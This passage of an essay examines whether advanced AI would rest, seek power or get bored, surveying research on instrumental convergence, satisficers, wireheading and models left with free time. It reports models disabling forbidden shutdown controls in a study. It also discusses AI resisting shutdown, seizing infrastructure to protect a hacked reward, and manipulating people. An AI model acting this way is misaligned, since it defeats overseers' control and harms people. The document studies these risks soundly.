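A simple model shows how this works. Suppose someone has 16 waking hours a day, works h of them for an hourly wage w, and receives a further N a day from investments. Suppose also that each doubling of income adds the same benefit, and so does each doubling of free time. The person chooses h to make this as large as possible:

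ln(N + wh) + ln(16 − h)

The solution is h = 8 − N/(2w), or zero if that is negative. Someone with no investments works eight hours. If the investments pay as much as eight hours' work, the person works four, and if they pay as much as sixteen, the person doesn't work at all. On this account, the roommate may have been rational, since he had cheap tastes and put a high value on his free time.

Software lacks some of these reasons to stop. It has no muscles to rest and doesn't need sleep. A language model may work less well after a very long session, but its operators can start a fresh copy.

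Copying also lets a program play on one computer while its copy works on another, whereas a person who works another hour loses an hour of play. Suppose a second computer costs $2 an hour to run and the copy on it earns $10 an hour. The program gains $192 a day without interrupting its game. It could keep adding computers until the hourly wage fell to $2 or it ran out of computers. The program still has to choose how to use scarce computing power, but that is different from choosing between work and rest.

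Extra resources might still be worth less to an AI the more it has, as extra income is to people, depending on its goal. A program whose goal is to win one game of chess soon has all the resources it needs, but for a program whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first.

Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had nobody to impress. People who already have enough to live on often go on accumulating wealth for comfort or status, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a machine without such motives would stop at some modest level. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything the machine valued. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to work out how best to run the planet.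 It would need to launch only one self-copying space probe to start collecting that material.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this style of reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him get many things he wants, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more than the wealth. People sometimes reply that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice much less to acquire wealth. But what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. Software can lack the human reasons for taking time off and still have others. The game-playing program, for example, might dislike having copies.

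### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people run together three different claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that AI would ruin humanity to gain power therefore has to show both that it would find power useful and that it would care little enough about the consequences to accept that outcome.

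Gallow tests the second claim by imagining an agent with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. If it faces a single choice between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is true even when one action would keep it alive and the other would destroy it, since it might prefer what would happen in the world without it.

He does find some weaker tendencies. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many simple cases it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also tends to keep its options open. Suppose somebody offers it a different prize each day for a hundred days, and the game ends when it accepts one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, and it can stick to a plan, there is a 99 percent chance that it will refuse the first. But waiting for a better prize is not much like seizing power.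 Having more options can even be a disadvantage, for example if other people resent the agent for having them.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem that people often cite as evidence that AI would resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of five permanent states, one of which is shutdown. If we pick the state it values most at random, it will want to shut down only one time in five. More generally, if we shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes, most of the shuffles will make it prefer actions that keep more outcomes available.

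Thorstad replies by imagining that an engineer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state it might, for example, count a different number of sheep. Dreamland contains most of the possible outcomes, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there and count sheep for ever. If that is right, engineers have an easy solution. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't predict what it will do by counting outcomes, and we can learn little about shutdown from the theorem either.

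Thorstad also asks why anyone should treat an agent's values as if they were picked at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but he would much rather help her across the street than rob her. He isn't likely to harm her because his upbringing and character weren't picked at random, and a trained AI's values aren't either.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open whether training would give an AI values like Thorstad's. He thinks this is fairly likely for systems that understand human morality. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. The conversation is good evidence that the model could recognise the right answer,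 but it doesn't show how a much more capable system would behave when it had something to gain.

### Agents that are easy to please

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position gives an agent every option that another does, and more, no rational agent of the kind he considers has a reason to prefer the narrower one. Survival often gives an agent this wider set of options, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing.

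Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney's proof uses two kinds of power over which outcome occurs. If there are ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12. The table shows how much of what it wants each agent can expect to get, on a scale from 0 to 1.

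| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes nine of the ten outcomes) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the single bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the single good one. Predicting which option an agent would choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

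Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would suit both of them perfectly. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power than to agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

How much they would risk for it still depends on how content they already are. Suppose both agents have only the second option in the table, but could instead try to seize absolute power. The attempt works 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves them with nothing they like, so it is worth 0.90. The hard-to-please agent will try, because its current option is worth only 0.25 to it. The easy-to-please agent won't, because it already has 0.92. It need not care about people to hold back, and it would try if the chance of success rose to 95 percent.

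Tarsney notes that some agents might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If we knew nothing about an agent, we would have no more reason to expect this dislike than to expect an intrinsic liking for it. Developers know more than that about a system they have trained, but they may not know enough to rule out such a liking. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be enough to worry about.

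### What current models do

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten AI models ordinary office and computing jobs. One job was to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ended it. The model could export its work, request an extension, or take a shortcut by disabling the shutdown controls. In most versions of the jobs, the rules forbade such shortcuts.

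The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when no honest method would work, whereas telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to have taken shortcuts mainly to finish the job, as the instrumental argument predicts. An urge to dominate would not explain this. But even when the shortcut was the only way to succeed, the models did not take it in most runs. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what an agent pursues therefore holds for these models, at least in low-stakes work.

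More training does not always make a model more likely to reason about such things as avoiding shutdown or hiding bad behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training. Another AI judged whether its answers to 76 test questions included such reasoning. Before preference training, 25 percent did. The last stage of training then rewarded the model for correct answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The share reached 46 percent early in that stage and fell to 12 percent by the end.

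The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end. The questions also measured only what the model wrote, and gave it nothing real to gain. Still, the result counts against the expectation that reinforcement learning steadily increases a system's desire for power.

### Thirty-two paperclips

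If limitless appetite is the danger, developers could try to build a satisficer, which stops at good enough, instead of a maximiser, which always prefers more of what it values. But giving a maximiser a modest goal doesn't turn it into a satisficer, as Bostrom shows with an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips.

Suppose the agent has made 32 items and is 99 percent sure that they all meet the specification. Each round of checks removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so the agent's confidence rises to 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent, but never reaches 100 percent. If the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking forever and keep acquiring equipment that might improve the checks.

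Even a slight dislike of each round would stop the agent. Suppose it dislikes a round as much as losing 0.1 percentage points of confidence. The first round is worthwhile because it adds 0.9 points, but the second would add only 0.09, so the agent stops after the first.

A real satisficer that required 95 percent confidence would accept the first batch without checking. But it would also accept any other plan that met the threshold. Buying some wire and bending it might give a 97 percent chance of success, and stealing a factory might give 99.9 percent. Both are good enough, so the agent has no reason to avoid the theft unless it also cares about not stealing. It might even build a maximiser to make the paperclips for it. A satisficer isn't necessarily idle, either. If its designers set the threshold at 99.9999 percent, it has to complete four rounds of checks on the first batch.

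The designers could tell it to choose whichever acceptable plan takes the least effort, which would make it more like the roommate. But the easiest plan for the machine might be very bad for everyone else. A superhumanly persuasive machine could get its paperclips by manipulating somebody into making them, much as Cegłowski's idle AI gets its brownies. MIRI concludes that researchers have to work out how to give a system limited ambitions, rather than hope that it will have them.

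### The Lebowski theorem

A superintelligence might find an easier way to satisfy itself than working. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. He named the "theorem" after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

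*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay on arguments against AI catastrophe, suggests that an AI clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips would have easier options, such as bribing someone to change its code or firing gamma rays at the part of its memory that records its score.

Researchers call it wireheading when a system tampers with the measurement of its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but rewards the wrong thing. A student who memorises the answers to a predictable exam is exploiting a bad test, which a better exam would fix. A student who changes the marks in the school's computer is wireheading, and could do so however good the exam was.

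*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a simple learning agent that moves around a grid to collect rewards. One square lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about nine quadrillion. If the agent's only goal is a high reading, going to that square is its best move.

Bach's joke applies to an agent like that, but not to one that wants paperclips. That agent would reject a plan to alter its score because the plan would produce no paperclips. For much the same reason, Hinton's mothers refuse to switch off their concern for their babies. However, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a paperclip maker could come to care only about its score without making any mistake in reasoning.

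An agent that cared only about its score would not necessarily be harmless. After setting the score to its maximum, it would want to keep it there, so it might try to stop people from repairing the sensor or switching off the computer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) notes that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure.

The more the agent cares about the future, the harder it would work to protect its score. Suppose it gets the maximum score every year until someone stops it, with a 1 percent chance of being stopped each year. It can expect about 100 years at the maximum. If it could reduce the risk to 0.01 percent by taking over the power supply, it could expect about 10,000, so a patient agent would have a strong reason to try. But if it valued each year only half as much as the one before, removing the risk completely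 would make its future just 1 percent better, so it might not try.

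## The immortal who runs out of interests: whether it would get bored

An agent that spent ten thousand years guarding its maximum score would be doing the same thing the whole time, and so would a machine that only made paperclips. No person could stand that, so some people hope that a superintelligence with a pointless goal would eventually tire of it. Yudkowsky and Soares often hear this hope from readers. They respond to it in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the example of an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible.

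In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (*Scientific American*, 2020), the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou raises the opposite worry, that boredom could make an advanced AI self-destructive or even sadistic.

The hope that a machine would give up on cubes and the fear that it would do damage for the sake of a change rely on different kinds of boredom. The first requires the machine to lose interest in the only thing it cared about, while the second requires only restlessness, like that of someone stuck in a waiting room.

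### Three hundred years of singing

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived long enough would lose interest in everything, and that it is therefore good that people die. He took his example from an opera by Janáček about a singer, Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. By the end she is so bored that she refuses a second dose.

An obvious reply is that people find new interests when they tire of old ones. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), reconstructs the argument in a way that allows for this:

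1. People have a reason to go on living only if they have projects that they want to be alive for, such as bringing up a child or seeing the world.
2. Every such project runs out after a finite time.
3. People's characters and histories limit what they could come to care about, so each person has only a finite number of possible projects.
4. So someone who lived for ever would eventually have no projects left, and no reason to go on.

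On this reading, Williams worried about having nothing left to pursue, not about pursuing one thing for a very long time. Gorman doubts the second step, because some projects may be inexhaustible for some people. A later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, adds that people might rekindle an old project after forgetting about it. Whether immortality would be boring then depends on the individual immortal's psychology.

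The second step is clearly false for the cube-maker. No number of cubes is enough for it, so its project lasts as long as there is titanium. It also doesn't need to find the work interesting. Gorman points out that a passenger who wants to fly to London takes an "interest" in finding the right seat on the plane, though nobody lives to find seats. The cube-maker could likewise dig ore only because it needs the titanium.

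*Eternal Existence and Eternal Boredom*, a forum post that compares AI with immortal humans, suggests that a self-aware system with unlimited time might work through every variation of its tasks and then stagnate. This argument depends on the assumption that the system was doing the tasks for their variety.

In Imperfect Cognitions' interview *Boredom* (2019), Elpidorou said that Williams must have meant something very different from the boredom psychologists study, though Elpidorou wasn't sure what.

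### Feeling bored and acting bored

Psychologists commonly define boredom as an unpleasant state of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. Boredom also changes what people do. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people repeatedly chose between two options, one of which came with more monotonous sights or sounds than the other. They began to avoid the more monotonous option, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. The variety each person had experienced helped predict their choices.

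A program could act bored without feeling anything, for example by switching tasks whenever it stopped learning. A person predicting its behaviour would not need to decide whether it had feelings.

Elpidorou wouldn't leave the question open, because he thinks boredom is a function that signals to an agent that its situation is unsatisfactory and pushes it to do something else. If he is right, any machine with that function is bored by definition. But calling the machine bored in this sense supports no predictions beyond the function itself, so we can't infer that the machine would hate the experience as people do.

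Bogdan (2023), in *Is Boredom an Indicator on the way to Singularity of Artificial Intelligence?*, goes further and suggests, as a hypothesis to provoke thought, that a system can't have human-like intelligence unless it can get bored and find its own way out. Part of his reasoning is that it takes intelligence to notice boredom and escape from it. That doesn't show that boredom is essential to intelligence, since it also takes intelligence to notice a toothache and find a dentist, and an intelligent system doesn't need to have toothaches.

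### What boredom does for people

In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (2021), Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues propose that mental fatigue and boredom both signal that a person could be learning something useful. Psychologists used to explain fatigue as the draining of some resource in the brain, such as glucose. In the newer account, fatigue signals the value of offline computation (stopping to replay past experience and work out its consequences), while boredom signals the value of exploration (trying something else in the outside world). A person who does either gives up some reward now to make better decisions later.

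In their account, the value of trying an option is what you expect it to pay plus the value of what it would teach you. They calculate the value of the lesson as

gain × need

where the gain is how much it would improve a later choice, and the need is how many such choices you expect to face, with distant ones counting for less.

One of their simulations has two options. The first always pays 1. The second starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round, with equal probability. An agent that has stuck with the first option for 100 rounds should still guess that the second pays 0, but the second has a 46 percent chance of now paying more than 1 and an 18 percent chance of paying at least 10. Trying it once would show what it pays now, and the agent could switch back if the result was bad. In the model, a task becomes more boring the longer it lasts because the alternatives might have changed,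 even though the task hasn't.

The model also predicts that people will explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and that both trivial and impossible tasks will bore them because neither teaches them anything. Agrawal and colleagues ran simulated agents in simple mazes and choice problems and compared the results with published findings, but did no new experiments on people.

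In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana and colleagues had participants predict numbers between 0 and 100. In one version the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, in another they were random, and in a third the experimenters revealed each number in advance. Participants were more bored when they had less to learn. When they could switch between versions, they spent the most time on the one with a pattern, although they would have earned more in the one where they already knew the answers.

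In another experiment, participants who knew that an interesting task was coming next found their current task more boring and explored more within it, although exploring didn't let them start the next task sooner. Human boredom therefore seems to respond to better opportunities even when people can't take them.

The model treats boredom and fatigue as separate signals, which fits badly with a published finding that a boring task raised people's reported fatigue more than a demanding one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have been misleading, or that bored people's minds wander, which tires them.

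Danckert and Elpidorou (*In search of boredom*, 2023) think exploration is only part of the explanation. They describe a study in which people sat in a room with nothing to do. Those who could see a half-finished Lego puzzle and other activities, but weren't allowed to touch them, were more bored than those in an empty room. This fits the idea that boredom tracks missed opportunities. But people often do tasks such as their tax returns even when they have better alternatives, and people who are very prone to boredom often fail to do anything about it. New things can also be boring if they mean nothing to the person. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom signals that people have left a "Goldilocks" zone in which a task engages their minds neither too little nor too much.

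The more human boredom depends on meaning and attention, the less reason we have to expect a machine to have all of it. The value of exploration is the part most likely to carry over, since any agent that has to learn about its options must choose between trying new ones and sticking with those it knows.

### When is it worth trying something new?

Suppose an agent has one option that it knows yields a reward of 0.6 per round, and an untried option that yields a fixed reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One trial will reveal that reward. The untried option yields 0.5 on average, so trying it gives up an average of 0.1 in that round. There is a 40 percent chance that its reward is higher than 0.6, and when it is, it is higher by 0.2 on average. The agent therefore gains an average of 0.08 in each later round, so it should explore if at least two rounds remain after the trial.

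If the known option gives a reward of 0.95, trying the other lowers the expected reward for that round by 0.45. The other option has only a 5 percent chance of being better, by an average of 0.025, so the expected gain in each later round is 0.00125. The agent should explore only if it has more than 360 later rounds.

For any known payment k of at least a half, the number of later rounds needed to break even is

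(2k − 1) / (1 − k)²

At 0.99 this comes to 9,800. A long future makes exploration more worthwhile, but each success makes it less so.

If the agent has a million rounds and an unlimited supply of untried options, it should keep trying new ones until it finds one that pays about 0.999, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. It should then choose that option for the remaining rounds, roughly 999,000 of them.

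Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) predicts roughly this behaviour from a paperclip maximiser. At first the maximiser would put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the search produced fewer improvements, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knew. Having used a method a trillion times would not give it a reason to change.

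Yudkowsky argues that people are different because they want novelty for its own sake, even though boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore. We would hate to play one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. But nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. He thinks we want a steady supply of novelty somewhere between those extremes.

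Suppose the agent in the example also likes novelty, and enjoys trying any option for the first time as much as an extra reward of 0.7. An untried option is then worth 1.2 on average, which is more than any familiar option can give. The agent will keep trying new options even in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns.

Yudkowsky warns against "universalizing anthropomorphic values", by which he means assuming that any rational agent will get bored because it has to explore. The agent without the extra 0.7 explores well without getting bored.

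### Tired of a method or tired of a goal

Some of his readers doubted that he had described human boredom correctly. One pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, as long as it brings them money and status. Another contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart* with players who always need the latest *Final Fantasy*. These are fair objections to his account of people, but they weaken the hope about superintelligence. If some humans can happily repeat themselves for decades, there is even less reason to think that every intelligent machine would find repetition unbearable.

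Another reader suggested that boredom keeps us moving between our goals, because we feel it when our current activity hasn't helped with some of them lately. A machine with several goals might behave similarly. If each further hour of work on one goal helped less, it would move on to another, and it might look restless to an observer. The cube-maker has only one goal, so it has no other to move on to.

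Tim Tyler made a more basic objection. He argued that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because it has exhausted the possibilities. While most possibilities are still unknown, an efficient agent should avoid exploring the same ones again, which Tyler sees as the main behavioural sign of boredom. He therefore regards boredom as useful for almost any goal, rather than peculiar to humans. Yudkowsky later agreed that there is a best way to balance exploring against repeating, but said that an agent following it would produce a future that people would find dull and worthless.

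Tyler is right that a superintelligence would start with an enormous amount to explore, and it might never finish. The world also changes, like the drifting option in the simulation, so it would occasionally need to check even a nearly perfect method against the alternatives. Yudkowsky's picture of endless repetition may therefore describe only a very late stage.

But the exploration that Tyler describes always serves a goal. A cube-maker that was bored in his sense would leave a furnace design it had thoroughly studied and try another one. It wouldn't take up the violin unless it expected that to lead to more cubes. *Boredom and curiosity*, a review of research on both, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something in particular. The cube-maker needs to be curious about titanium, but it doesn't need to be bored in this sense.

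### Useful when young

A built-in push towards novelty may still help a machine that doesn't yet know how to explore well. *Against Against Boredom*, a forum essay, compares boredom to simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions. A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck, like a climber who always walks uphill and ends up on a small hill beside a mountain. Simulated annealing sometimes makes the program step down so that it can find the mountain. Programmers usually make these downward steps rarer as the search goes on.

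Someone training a very capable AI might treat boredom the same way. One suggestion from another forum discussion is to give the system an innate boredom drive during its "childhood" and let that drive fade to nothing. By then the system would have learned to judge when exploring is worthwhile, and could make that judgment more flexibly than a fixed drive would allow.

Researchers have been building drives like this for decades. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four common features of this work: the system learns to predict its surroundings, updates its predictions as it acts, is rewarded for getting better at something, and chooses actions based on that reward. Rewarding improvement is better than rewarding surprise alone, which could keep a machine watching random static for ever, whereas Geana's participants would have got bored of it.

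This work complicates the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares give on their book's website. They write that an AI won't experience boredom "by default", because it will have its own strange mix of motives, and that if it did get bored, it would be bored by different things than humans are. The second point is sound, since a machine might find two cubes that differ by one atom fascinatingly different. But whether a system gets bored by default depends on how developers train it. In Yudkowsky's own account, humans came to want novelty for its own sake because exploring had been useful. Developers could give a system a similar taste by rewarding it for learning. A system trained on human writing might also have picked up some of our habits, which researchers can look for in today's models.

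Even a machine that liked novelty wouldn't necessarily stop making cubes. It might make them in endlessly different ways, or spend some of its time on other things, which might be no better for people.

### What bored people do

Elpidorou's argument that we should worry has two main premises:

1. Smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to have something like boredom.
2. People often do harmful things because they are bored, so autonomous machines that get bored might too.

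He supports the first premise by asking how a learning machine would manage without boredom. It might be endlessly amused by one stimulus, learn the same fact again and again, or sit idle with no plan to change. The exploration example suggests a partial answer. An agent that calculates what it could gain by trying something else won't get stuck like this, unless it has good reason to stay where it is. If that calculation counts as boredom, the premise is plausible, but it doesn't yet imply restlessness or distress.

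For the second premise, he cites people who blamed boredom after they set forests on fire, stole a tank or committed mass murder. But in the 2019 interview he compared boredom to pain, which is unpleasant but protects us, and said it can move people to exercise, create or care for others as easily as to harm them.

Experiments with electric shocks make it doubtful that a machine would share the harmful side of boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which people sat alone with their thoughts, and many chose to shock themselves, even though they had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Later studies found that bored people shocked themselves more often than sad people did. The shock could teach people very little, so the value of exploration poorly explains why they chose it. They seem to have found boredom so unpleasant that almost any change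 was welcome. A machine that explored only to serve its goal would not have this reason to hurt itself or anyone else.

A superhuman system's exploration can do harm even if the system doesn't suffer from boredom, just as a scientist can run an experiment without being miserable. The system could learn a lot by starting a forest fire, especially if it had never seen one. If developers rewarded a powerful system for learning about people, it might learn fastest by experimenting on them.

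Elpidorou is particularly concerned about a superintelligence that people keep confined for safety. He expects its demand for engagement to grow quickly while its opportunities stay the same, so its keepers would have to entertain it as well as guard it. He accepts that nobody can be sure machines will ever be bored. But his concern would be reasonable if developers had given the system a lasting taste for novelty, because there is much more novelty outside its confinement than inside. Its keepers might occupy it for a while with puzzles, but puzzles would not help confine a system that wants to make titanium cubes, because it would want to get out to obtain titanium.

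## Language models given free time or tedious work

Researchers can't test a cube-making superintelligence, but they have given today's language models tedious work, free time and ten imaginary hours with nothing to do. These models learned from human writing, which includes many complaints about dull jobs, so they might act bored in situations where the cube-maker would carry on.

### Eighty conversions or a hundred and sixty

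*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured tedium aversion, a tendency to choose less of a task when it is repetitive than when it is creative. The study tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model had to choose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other, and then do the one it chose.

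The tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors and inventing funny meanings for acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. Most choices ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. Choices involving metaphors ranged from one against two to 16 against 32, because metaphors take more words. Each model made 900 choices.

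A model that simply favoured short answers would pick the shorter version of everything. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of task at similar lengths, which they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each model and task, they fitted a curve for the probability of choosing the shorter version:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log₂ T))

Here T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's choices. If b is positive, the model becomes more likely to choose the shorter version as the work gets longer. The tedium gap is the average of the curve for tedious tasks minus the average of the curve for creative ones, both taken over the middle of the model's range of lengths. If a model's averages were 75 percent for tedious tasks and 55 percent for creative ones, its tedium gap would be 0.20.

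The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Among the nine that answered without reasoning first, it was 0.58, which is weak evidence from so few models. In both groups, more capable models were more likely to choose the shorter tedious task. In the reasoning group, they were also more likely to choose the longer creative one.

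Wang and colleagues left out each model family in turn to check whether one company's models were producing the trend. The trend was weakest without Google's Gemini models, with a correlation of 0.49 (p = 0.05), which would mean that capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the gap. When they used only the models' rank order, the correlation fell to 0.40 (p = 0.11). A trend probably exists, but 20 models are too few to show how strong it is. The gap also rose with six other measures, including the model's release date, so something else about newer models could be responsible. Wang and colleagues don't claim that capability is the cause.

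They argue that the models weren't just saving tokens, because creative tasks of the same length didn't have the same effect. But the tedious tasks also had right answers, which the creative ones didn't. A model that gets 99 percent of its conversions right will finish 80 without a mistake about 45 percent of the time, and 160 about 20 percent of the time. Training that punished mistakes might have taught models to choose the shorter list, especially as the prompt told them not to show any working. The trend counts somewhat against this explanation, since more capable models make fewer mistakes, although they may also be better at predicting when they will make one.

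The models had other preferences that are harder to connect with boredom. When Wang and colleagues offered them pairs of questions, they preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Among professional tasks, they favoured scientific and technical jobs over real estate. Some choices reflected only the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever professional task came first by about 257 to 1, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for such biases before comparing the tasks.

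### What they do with free time

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write 20 essays about anything it wanted. Another AI labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The most common theme was memory, followed by attention. Other themes included silence and stillness. The researchers then used an AI to write 20 questions that could have prompted essays like these, and mixed them with 180 real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the AI-written questions to every category of Quora question.

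Wang and colleagues call this "leisure"-seeking, but a model had to write an answer whichever question it chose, so it was choosing a subject rather than time off.

In another test, the models were told that they had some free time and could use a computer terminal and the web for up to ten turns. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models used more tools, covered more topics and were more likely to use all ten turns. Cegłowski's example of the idle roommate would lead us to expect the opposite. But competence explains part of the difference, because some weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up early.

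Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, let models run for longer and gave them a memory. At the end of each cycle, each model wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with that note. It could also save other information and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't do anything else in the outside world. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run.

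The models' prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." But it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!", so a model that did nothing would arguably have been disobeying the prompt.

All 18 runs followed one of three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it designed experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its own, and only Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time.

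One run of o3 worked on a search method based on how ants lay scent trails. It added a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs by reading the code, which it could not run. In one Gemini run, the model predicted its first action in the next cycle and then did something else. It reported this as an exciting discovery and planned to try again with a vaguer prediction.

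No model asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session ended. That is mildly reassuring, but the prompt didn't mention that the session would end after ten cycles, so the models had little reason to resist. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour, and doesn't claim that the models were conscious. But all six models were trained on human writing and still behaved quite differently from one another, so their later training probably mattered too.

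### Ten hours and nothing to do

Kellogg's *Does AI Get Bored?* describes an informal test that gave models much less encouragement. Each model was told it had ten hours to use however it wanted. The time left depended on how much text the model had written. GPT-5, for example, had a budget of 100,000 tokens, so after writing 30,000 it had seven hours left. The only reply it got was the time remaining, such as "7 hours and 0 minutes to go".

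Most models soon began to repeat themselves, which Kellogg calls "collapse". One kept asking whether the user wanted to set a timer, offering almost the same list of suggestions each time. Kimi K2 drew clock faces. Some models with a web search tool looked up what to do when bored, but only to pass ideas on to the user.

A few models did something more elaborate. DeepSeek R1 wrote pages of calculations about how to convert the remaining hours into minutes, and K2 wrote poems about waiting. In one conversation, GPT-5 planned a routine and kept to it, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and practising memory exercises.

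Kellogg considers the views that collapse is what boredom looks like in a language model and that the model is merely producing likely text. These models did the same thing for hours, much like a bored child repeatedly asking "Are we there yet?", but boredom usually pushes people to do something different. For the purpose of predicting behaviour, a model that sends nearly identical messages all day acts as though it can't get bored.

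The clock may also have exaggerated the differences between models. The model that kept offering to set a timer used about four minutes with each reply, so it would have needed about 150 replies to fill the ten hours. A model that wrote several pages at a time needed far fewer replies, so it had fewer chances to repeat itself.

Three models took part in both Szeider's experiment and Kellogg's test. GPT-5 set itself projects in both, which suggests a fairly stable habit. In Szeider's experiment, where the prompt called it an explorer and gave it a memory, Opus 4.1 explored philosophical questions for ten cycles. In Kellogg's test, where it had only a countdown to respond to, it opened with deep remarks but soon began repeating itself. Sonnet 4 studied itself in all three of Szeider's runs but couldn't reliably stop repeating itself in Kellogg's test. Seeing only one of the tests would give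 a misleading idea of what Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4 does when left alone.

### Four rooms of letters

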